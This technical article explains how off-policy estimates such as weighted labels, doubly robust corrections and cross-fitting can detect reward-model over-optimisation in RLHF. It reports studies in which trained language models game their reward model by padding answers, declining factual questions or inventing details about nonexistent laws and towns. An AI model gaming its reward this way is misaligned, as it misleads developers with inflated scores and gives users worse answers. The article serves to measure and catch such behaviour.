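# Detecting reward-model over-optimisation with off-policy estimates of policy improvement

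## Reward-model over-optimisation and the problem of measuring improvement

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good people would judge a response to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of language-model training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If this goes on for too long, the score keeps rising while the quality that people would find in the responses stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Off-policy evaluation is an older set of statistical methods, with roots in medicine and online advertising, for estimating how a new decision rule would perform from records made under an old one. Applying it to RLHF raises the question of whether people's existing judgements of an earlier model's responses can be used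 to tell if the newly trained model has improved or only scores higher.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. RLHF starts from a policy that has learned to imitate example responses. This policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. It is called the logging policy, written $\pi_0$, because the recorded judgements are about its responses.

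A pick between two responses contains no number, so the developer needs an assumption that links picks to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $R(x,y)$ and lets the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

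Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response wins about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training then fits a network $r(x,y)$ to the recorded choices by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss is close to zero when the network scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and it grows with the margin when the order is wrong.

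The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. Anyone comparing scores across reward models must first fix a zero and a unit. The annotators' choices are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. A network trained on such data can easily learn a feature that happens to correlate with approval. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

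### Training a policy against the score

The next step trains a new policy $\pi$, the target policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average score of the new policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times this log-ratio from the score of each response, so a response that the new policy favours far more than the old one did needs a higher score to offset the penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on responses from $\pi_0$, and its predictions should be trusted less the further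 the new responses depart from those.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimise a score, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws $n$ responses from $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 4.5 nats for $n = 256$.

Optimising against a reward model can bring large, real improvements. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. A rising score is therefore some evidence of improvement, but it is hard to say how much the model has improved.

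### The gold-reward-model experiments

Tracking over-optimisation requires measuring the true quality of a policy's responses at many points during optimisation. Human labels are too expensive for this, because the differences are small and each point needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. At every stage, they could score the responses with both the gold model and the proxy at almost no cost.

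The two scores rose together at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly it erodes. A little calculus on the first formula puts the peak at $d = a/2b$; at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test. The three chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the outcome up to $n = 60{,}000$.

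Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$. Training on more comparisons helped once there were more than about 2,000, but with fewer the proxies barely beat chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty also coincided with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. They could suppress over-optimisation with the penalty alone, but only at a weight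 of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The KL divergence doesn't show where the peak lies either. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain. A policy can also move a long way in directions that affect neither score, or change its behaviour substantially while the divergence stays small. A developer who watches only the reward-model score and the divergence sees both rise and can't tell whether the policy has passed the peak.

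### Splitting the score gain in two

A few definitions make the missing quantity precise. A label is a judgement from the standard that the reward model imitates, whether that standard is a panel of people or a gold model. The true value $V(\pi)$ is the average label that a policy's responses would receive, and the average score $S(\pi)$ is the average output of the reward model on the same responses. The exploitation gap $G$ is the gain in average score minus the gain in true value, so that

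$$\underbrace{V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)}_{\text{true gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{S(\pi) - S(\pi_0)}_{\text{score gain}} \;-\; G.$$

The identity holds by definition, provided that scores and labels share a unit. Its use is to separate what is cheap from what is dear. To measure the score gain, a developer lets both policies write responses and runs the reward model over them, as many times as precision demands. Everything difficult sits in $G$. Write $e(x,y)$ for the reward model's error on one response, the score minus the expected label. Then

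$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e(x,y)],$$

the average error on the new policy's responses minus the average error on the old policy's.

A reward model can be wrong without doing harm. If every score is too high by the same constant, the two averages shift equally and $G$ stays at zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that an error's effect depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. It adds that the curve of true value has no fixed shape when the proxy is imperfect, and may rise throughout or fall from the start.

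A positive gap is also compatible with steady improvement. Suppose the score equals the label plus independent noise, and both the label and the noise are normally distributed. Picking responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of the label, two thirds of the score gain is real and one third is gap at every level of optimisation, and the true value never turns down. Gao and colleagues used this argument to conclude that something besides such noise produced their falling curves. They mainly suspected that the reward model failed on responses unlike those in its training data, such as very long answers when the training data contained only cases where length went with quality. Detecting a positive $G$ is therefore not enough to decide whether to deploy a policy, because the policy has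 become worse only if $G$ exceeds the score gain.

### How large the gap is in current models

The 2022 policies were from the GPT-3 family. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used a similar design with newer open models. Their policies and proxies came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, and their two gold models had 8 billion parameters each. They report a "capture index", which is the exploitation gap as a share of the score gain. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on which policy and proxy were paired.

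The gold score in these runs mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because the reward model's score kept rising after the true gain had stopped. Wang's team attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, although at their weight of 0.005 a divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by only half a unit.

Different behaviours accounted for the gap under each proxy. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of trials. This was a smaller increase, since the starting policies already did so in 83% and 95%.

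These policies have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a model again stands in for the true reward. If the gold models share an error with the proxy, gains from exploiting that error count as real improvement, so the measured gap may be too small. However, judge models from another family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of test pairs, which makes a gross distortion unlikely.

True value can still fall outright. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubric rewards, where a grader checks each response against a list of criteria. On medical questions outside the training domain, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

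More comparisons help to close the gap, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain that any amount of optimisation reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over that five-hundredfold range of data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy. Updating the reward model during training does not reliably close the gap either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that predicted only a numerical score became over-optimised within 200 steps in every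 round, even though each update had brought it back into line with the expert judgements. Developers should expect some gap in any run and have reason to estimate its size.

### Evaluating a policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation was developed for decisions that are hard to test directly. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor. The log records whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether they would have clicked on the others. The owner wants to know what a new selection rule would earn, but testing it on real users takes time and money. In medicine, such an experiment also raises ethical concerns because it would be on patients. Off-policy evaluation instead reweights the old records to estimate how the new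 rule would perform. If the old rule showed a certain advertisement to 10% of some group of visitors and the new rule would show it to 50%, each record of that group seeing that advertisement counts five times. This factor of five is an importance weight, an idea that the field traces to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on survey sampling. Later estimators combine these weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes.

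A language model can generate a million test responses without anyone reading them, whereas a website needs a million visitors to show a million test advertisements. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all, to evaluate their proxies. Trusted labels are harder to obtain. Ackermann and colleagues describe new human comparisons of the current policy's responses as costly and time-consuming, so they use importance weights. The developer of a language model can also compute the probability of any logged response under both policies, which a website often has to estimate. However, language models have far more possible actions. Dudík and colleagues assume a finite and usually small set, such as a list of advertisements, while a single prompt has too many possible responses to count.

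Old labels show the reward model's error on responses that the logging policy wrote, which is the second average in the formula for the exploitation gap, $G$. The first average concerns responses that the target policy writes, and old labels help estimate it only to the extent that the logging policy sometimes wrote similar responses. If training has led the policy to a kind of response that the old records do not contain, reweighting cannot estimate the reward model's error on it, and the developer would have to buy new labels.

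How alike the two policies are can differ greatly between optimisation methods. Best-of-256 sampling stays below 4.6 nats of divergence, so its responses are, as a geometric average, less than 100 times as likely under the new policy as under the old. The Qwen policies that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning ended at 112 and 119 nats, and at 112 nats the same factor is more than $10^{48}$.

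## What each off-policy estimate measures

Off-policy evaluation has four standard estimates of a new policy's value. They differ in whether they average scores or labels, and in which policy generated the responses. A small example with known answers shows these differences.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a plain answer, a good answer, and a padded answer that is long and adds little. The reward model scores the plain and good answers correctly, but it has learned to reward length, so it gives the padded answer 0.9 where people would give it 0.2.

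| Response | True reward | Score | Probability under $\pi_0$ | Probability under $\pi$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 |

Training has moved most of the probability onto the padded answer. The average score rises from 0.595 to 0.83 while the true value falls from 0.56 to 0.41, so the exploitation gap $G$ is 0.235 + 0.15 = 0.385. The padded answer's importance weight $w$ is 0.60/0.05 = 12. A developer can compute the scores and the weights but does not know the true rewards. The developer does have a log of 1,000 responses from $\pi_0$, each with a label. For now, the labels are noise-free numbers.

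### The direct estimate

The direct estimate lets the target policy write $m$ fresh responses $y'_j$ and averages their scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x_j, y'_j), \qquad y'_j \sim \pi.$$

As $m$ grows, this estimate converges to the average score $S(\pi)$, which is 0.83 in the example. It needs no weights, and no labels beyond those used to train the reward model. With 1,000 fresh responses, its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the number it converges to) is about 0.004, so it is very precise. However, it overstates the true value by 0.42, and sampling more responses would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

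Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that the analyst fits the reward predictor without reference to the policy under evaluation, so the predictor may be accurate mainly on actions that the new policy rarely takes. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from data. The problem is worse in RLHF because training against a reward model favours responses with high scores, and so tends to find the ones that the model overrates. A new advertising rule, by comparison, might lead to cases that the predictor handles badly, but only by accident.

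### Weighting labels and weighting scores

The importance-weighted estimate uses the logged responses instead. Writing $\ell_i$ for the label of the $i$-th of $n$ logged responses, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_i, \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

A cancellation explains why it works. For any quantity $f$ that attaches a number to each response,

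$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w f] = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\, f(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f].$$

The only requirement is that $\pi_0$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can write. If $f$ is the label, the weighted average converges to the true value $V(\pi)$. In the example, the three kinds of response contribute 0.05, 0.24 and 0.12, which add up to 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.019 at 1,000 labels. The plain average of the same labels estimates the old policy's value, 0.56. The difference of −0.15 is about eight standard errors from zero, so the developer can use labels that people gave before the new policy existed to tell that it is worse.

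If $f$ is the score, the same cancellation gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,r] = S(\pi)$, an identity that Jiang and Li use to prove that their estimator is unbiased. In the example, the weighted scores average 0.83, the same as the direct estimate. Weighting the scores therefore measures the same thing as the direct estimate but less precisely, with a standard error of 0.073 instead of 0.004. A log that contains the reward model's scores but no labels cannot be used to detect exploitation, however long it is and however similar the two policies are, because the information about the reward model's errors is in the labels.

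If a judge model supplied the labels, any error the judge shares with the reward model stays hidden, as with the gold models. Noise in the labels matters less because it averages out. If each label is a yes or a no, and the true rewards in the table are the chances of a yes, the estimate still converges to 0.41, but its standard error doubles to 0.040.

The weights average 1 over the logging policy's responses, as the identity shows when $f$ equals 1 everywhere. In a finite log they usually average a little more or less. The self-normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

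$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If a log of 1,000 responses happens to contain 60 padded ones instead of the expected 50, along with 690 plain and 250 good, the weights average 1.12. The importance-weighted estimate is then 0.433 and the self-normalised estimate is 0.387, so both differ from the true value of 0.41 by about 0.023. Adding 10 to every label changes nothing of substance if the reward scale has no natural zero. The self-normalised estimate rises by exactly 10, but the importance-weighted estimate rises by 11.2, which increases its error from 0.023 to 1.2.

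Swaminathan and Joachims note in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the self-normalised estimate stays within the range of the observed labels, which the ordinary weighted average may not. The self-normalised estimate is biased in finite logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows, and the trade-off is usually worthwhile. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small grids to an Atari driving game. No method was the most accurate in every environment, but among the estimates that rely only on weighting, the self-normalised ones tended to be more accurate.

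### The doubly robust correction as a detector

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct estimate and adds a weighted average of the reward model's errors on the logged responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\ell_i - r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Setting $f$ to label minus score in the cancellation shows what the added term measures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,(\ell - r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell - r\big] = V(\pi) - S(\pi).$$

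The correction estimates the average of label minus score over the target policy's responses, even though none of those responses has been labelled. A negative correction means that the reward model overrates the target policy by the correction's absolute value. Adding the correction to the direct estimate of $S(\pi)$ gives an estimate of $V(\pi)$.

In the example, plain and good answers contribute nothing to the correction, because their scores are right. Each padded answer in the log contributes $12 \times (0.2 - 0.9) = -8.4$. Padded answers make up 5% of the log, so the correction averages −0.42 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.83 − 0.42 = 0.41. The variance of a single term is $0.05 \times 8.4^2 - 0.42^2 \approx 3.35$, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{3.35/1000} \approx 0.058$. The correction is more than seven standard errors below zero, which is clear evidence of exploitation.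 With yes-or-no labels, the standard error rises only to 0.068.

| Quantity | Converges to | Value in the example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, 1,000 fresh responses | $S(\pi)$ | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Weighted scores, 1,000 logged responses | $S(\pi)$ | 0.83 | 0.073 |
| Weighted labels | $V(\pi)$ | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| Self-normalised labels | $V(\pi)$ | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| Doubly robust estimate | $V(\pi)$ | 0.41 | 0.058 |
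| Correction alone | $V(\pi) - S(\pi)$ | −0.42 | 0.058 |

To get the exploitation gap $G$, the developer reverses the correction's sign and subtracts the average overrating on the old policy's responses, which is the unweighted average of score minus label in the same log. Here that gives 0.42 − 0.035 = 0.385. The subtraction is needed because a harmless constant error of 0.42 on every response would also produce a correction of −0.42.

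Another way to measure the same average is to label some of the new policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, did this for five policies answering prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. They used GPT-5's judgements as the trusted labels and learned to predict them from a cheaper judge's scores, using responses from a base policy. The predictions held up for a clone of the base policy, a premium model and a policy with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. That policy had not learned its behaviour by training against the judge, so it was overrated but not over-optimised. The average gap between its labels and predictions is still the quantity that the correction estimates.

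The correction detects exploitation only if $r$ is the reward model that the policy trained against. The doubly robust formula accepts any predictor, and a developer who wants only the new policy's value would benefit from a better one, but the correction would then measure that predictor's error. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles, using one function to select responses and another to predict their reward.

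In the example, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error three times that of the weighted labels, despite its reputation for low variance. In the variance formulas of Dudík and colleagues, rare actions add variance to both estimates. The added variance grows with the square of the expected reward for weighted labels, and with the square of the predictor's error for the doubly robust estimate. Subtracting a prediction therefore helps when the error is smaller than the reward. This was the case in their tests on nine classification datasets, where the doubly robust estimate had the lower total error. In the example, the padded answer has a reward of 0.2 and an error of 0.7, so subtracting the prediction increases the variance. Over-optimisation tends to create such cases because the responses with the largest weights are often the ones that the reward model gets most wrong.

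The advantage of plain weighted labels here also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every label and score would raise the standard error of the weighted labels from 0.019 to 0.098, but would not change those of the self-normalised and doubly robust estimates. It makes sense to use the correction to check whether the reward model overrates the new policy, and self-normalised labels to check whether the policy has become worse.

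### When the log contains comparisons

Most RLHF logs contain comparisons instead of numerical labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, show how to reweight such data. Suppose that $\pi_0$ wrote both responses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, independently, and let $Z$ be 1 if the person chose $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The target policy's win rate against the logging policy is then

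$$P(\pi \succ \pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y_1)\,Z + w(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

Weighting $Y_1$ makes it count as a response from $\pi$, while $Y_2$ still counts as a response from $\pi_0$. The average of $w(Y_1)Z$ is therefore the chance that a response from the new policy beats one from the old. The roles of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ can also be swapped, and averaging the two versions lowers the variance because it uses each comparison twice.

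Only one of $Z$ and $1-Z$ is nonzero, so the expression in brackets is the weight of the winning response, and the win rate is half the winners' average weight. The weights of all responses average 1, so the new policy beats the old one exactly when winners have a higher average weight than losers. This requires training to have shifted probability towards the responses that people had already preferred.

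Suppose that annotators in the example always choose the better response and split ties at random. The winners' weights average 0.635, so the new policy wins 31.75% of the time, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 pairs. A model that always predicts a win for the higher-scoring response would put the win rate at 86.75%. Xu and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, which corrects the predicted win rate by the average of

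$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w(Y_1) - w(Y_2)\big)\big(Z - \hat g\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the predicted chance that $Y_1$ wins. In the example this correction is −55 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. It does the same work for comparisons as the average of weighted label minus score does for numerical labels.

If the two responses are drawn independently, weighting both measures the new policy's win rate against itself, so the average of $w(Y_1)w(Y_2)Z$ is always one half. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) weights whole lists of responses, but its policies produce ranked lists without repeats. It defines a policy's value as the chance that the response the policy ranks first is also the one people like best in its list. A high value shows that the policy orders its own responses as people would, but all of them could still be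 bad.

The win-rate formula also depends on where the logged pairs came from. Xu and colleagues note that public preference datasets often contain responses from a different model or a mixture of models. The developer then has to estimate the probabilities in the denominator of the weights, for instance by fine-tuning a model to imitate the logged responses. The estimated win rate is against the model or mixture that produced those responses, not the model that training started from.

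No weighting of comparisons recovers the 0.41. If some function $R(x,y)$ explains every choice in the log, so does $R(x,y) + C(x)$ for any $C$ that depends only on the prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward. $C(x)$ does not affect the gain from one policy to another, because both policies answer the same prompts and the term cancels.

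The Bradley–Terry model gives the gain a unit by tying the size of a reward difference to how often people choose the better response. Under that model, the true gain equals the average log-odds that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi_0$. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) derives this kind of relation and stresses how much it assumes. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. A single comparison gives a winner but not the odds of winning, so estimating the average log-odds takes either a fitted reward model, with its errors, or many repeated judgements of the same pair.

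Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, comparisons may not determine even the sign of the gain. If the good answer's true reward in the example rises from 0.8 to 5, annotators who always choose the better response make the same choices, and the win rate stays at 31.75%. But the true gain changes from −0.15 to +0.06, because the small increase in good answers now outweighs everything else. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only evaluations that respect both people's choices and how often each policy writes each response are the win rate and variants that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability. A developer with a comparison log should therefore check the reward model's predicted win rate against the weighted one, and treat any estimate of average reward as conditional on the model that produced it.

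### What "doubly robust" promises

The name comes from statistical problems in which the analyst has to estimate both the rewards and the probabilities behind the weights. If either model is correct, the estimate converges to the true value. Dudík and colleagues express this through the bias that remains when both are wrong. Let $\hat\pi_0$ be the logging probabilities that the analyst uses and $e$ the reward model's error, score minus expected label. In the notation used here, their result is

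$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[e\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0}{\hat\pi_0}\right)\right].$$

Each response adds to the estimate's error the product of the error in its weight and the reward model's error on that response. If all the weights in the example were 10% too small, the correction would shrink from −0.42 to −0.378, and the final estimate would be too high by 0.042, a tenth of the reward model's error.

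When the weights are exactly right, the estimate has no bias, however bad the reward model is. Jiang and Li point out that when the probabilities are known, the method's benefit is lower variance, not extra protection against bias. This case applies to a developer who controls both policies. The developer runs the check because the reward model may be wrong about the new policy's responses, so the reward model can't be relied on to correct for wrong weights, and the result depends on the weights.

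Xu and colleagues tested whether the estimate stays accurate when either its preference model or its weights are wrong. They used a policy trained to write positive film reviews, whose true win rate over its starting policy was 68.1%. To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers. To make the weights wrong, they computed them from a model without the fine-tuning. Across 500 simulations, the error fell substantially with more data as long as either the preference model or the weights were correct. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. The test supports the theory, but random predictions are a mild failure because they are not biased towards the responses that the new policy has learned to write.

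The weights can fail even when the developer knows both policies. A few very large weights make any weighted average unstable, so practitioners often cap them. If the developer caps the weights in the example at 3, the correction shrinks from −0.42 to −0.105 and the doubly robust estimate becomes 0.725. This is well above the old policy's 0.56, so a policy that has become worse appears to have improved. The standard error also falls from 0.058 to 0.014, which makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Capping moves the doubly robust estimate towards the direct estimate, which depends on the score whose accuracy is in doubt. Applying the capped weights to the labels alone would give 0.32, or 0.58 after self-normalisation. If the three estimates agree without a cap but differ with one, the cap is probably distorting them.

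The same effect can occur without a cap if padded answers are so rare under $\pi_0$ that the log contains none, because the correction is then exactly zero. Errors in the computed probabilities can also distort the weights. A clone of the logging policy should have a weight of 1 on every response, but Landesberg and Narayan found that their clone's weights were uneven enough to reduce the effective sample size to 26% of the log.

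Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey with missing answers in which both models were wrong, though each correlated at about 0.9 with the truth. None of the doubly robust methods they tried beat plain prediction of the missing answers, and they concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one". Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the weights in this simulation varied enormously, which made the doubly robust estimates skewed and erratic. They agreed that plain prediction may be preferable in such conditions. That advice is reasonable for a survey but doesn't help detect over-optimisation, because plain prediction is the direct estimate, which relies on the reward model again. When the reward model is suspect and the weights are unusable, the developer has to label some of the new policy's responses.

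Good weights alone are not enough, because the proofs also assume that the labels in the correction are independent of both the target policy and the reward model. Jiang and Li ensure this by setting aside separate data for the evaluation.

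## Why the check needs data that training did not use

In RLHF this independence is easy to lose, because the obvious log to use for the check is the one used to train the reward model. The policy has then learned from the log's labels indirectly, through the reward model. A developer may also use the same log to choose between checkpoints, the copies of the policy saved during training. Both uses tend to make the new policy look better than it is. Using a second reward model as the judge solves only part of the problem.

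### Reusing the reward model's training labels

The doubly robust correction averages weighted residuals, where a residual is label minus score. Training pushes the scores towards the labels, so residuals are smaller on the training data than on new data. Suppose the log in the earlier example is spread over 1,000 prompts, each with a plain, a good and a padded answer. Suppose also that the reward model still gives 0.9 to padded answers it has not seen, but has memorised enough about the logged responses to close 90% of the gap between score and label. The correction then shrinks from −0.42 to −0.042, and the doubly robust estimate rises from 0.41 to 0.788, well above the old policy's 0.56. As with capped weights, the standard error shrinks too, here tenfold to 0.006.

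A much weaker fit can still matter if the log is large. If memorisation closes only 5% of the distance, the correction is off by 0.021, which is less than half a standard error with 1,000 labels but nearly four standard errors with 100,000. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) gives an artificial example in which each prediction moves a small part of the way from the truth towards the observed outcome. As the sample grows, that part shrinks and the predictions become more accurate, but the bias in the final estimate grows relative to its standard error. Splitting the data removed the bias in the paper's simulation.

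Sample splitting means training the reward model on one half of the log and computing the residuals on the other half. The noise in the second half's labels cannot have influenced the reward model. However, the correction now rests on 500 labels instead of 1,000, so its standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.082. Cross-fitting avoids this loss by rotating the roles:

1. Divide the log at random into $K$ parts, for instance five parts of 200 labels, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
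2. Set one part aside and train a reward model on the other 800 labels.
3. Average this model's scores on fresh responses from the target policy, and add the weighted average of label minus score on the 200 labels set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and average the five results.

Writing $r^{(-k)}$ for the model trained without part $k$, and $I_k$ for the records in that part, the estimate is

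$$\hat V_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\hat V_{\text{direct}}^{(-k)} + \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k} w_i\big(\ell_i - r^{(-k)}(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Cross-fitting uses every label in the estimate, but only with models that were not trained on that label. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review, calls using the same data for training and estimation "double-dipping". In simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), bias-correcting formulas often gave unreliable inferences without cross-fitting, which suggests that it is needed in practice.

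The same problem can arise without training a network. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a language-model judge's prompt to match human labels on a small subset of a test suite. The judge agreed exactly with people 80% of the time on that subset, but 51.9% on the full suite.

The five corrections measure the errors of the five new reward models, not those of the original model used to train the policy. A developer could still subtract the cross-fitted estimate of $V(\pi)$ from the original model's average score to see how far that model overrates the policy. But the cross-fitted estimate is reliable only if the labels have not influenced the policy.

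### Training the policy on the same log

Suppose that every prompt has two possible answers, that people approve of each answer half the time, and that $\pi_0$ writes both equally often. Every policy then has a true value of 0.5. The log contains one answer per prompt, labelled 1 if approved and 0 otherwise. A reward model that memorises these labels gives each logged answer its label as a score and each unseen answer 0.5. The policy that maximises this score gives the logged answer if it was approved and the other answer if it was not. Approved answers in the log therefore have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the importance-weighted estimate from the same log is 1.0, twice the true value.

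The developer could not detect the problem from the weights, which are exact and never exceed 2. They also average 1, so self-normalisation does not change the estimate. The doubly robust estimate with the original reward model is 0.75. Cross-fitting raises it to 1.0, because a model that has not seen a prompt predicts 0.5 for both answers and the weighted residuals add another 0.5. Cross-fitting ensures that the reward model used for each prompt was not trained on that prompt's label, but the label has already influenced the policy.

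New labels on the same logged responses would give the correct 0.5 here. They would not help if the policy had also learned which responses the log contains. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, after the logging probabilities, or propensities, in the weights. A version of their example has 100 possible prompts and 100 possible responses, and $\pi_0$ chooses responses at random. One response to each prompt earns a reward of 2 and the others earn 1, so no policy can have a value above 2. If no prompt appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged responses has a weight of 100 on every record and an estimated value of at least 100. The labels are already correct, so collecting them again would not change the estimate.

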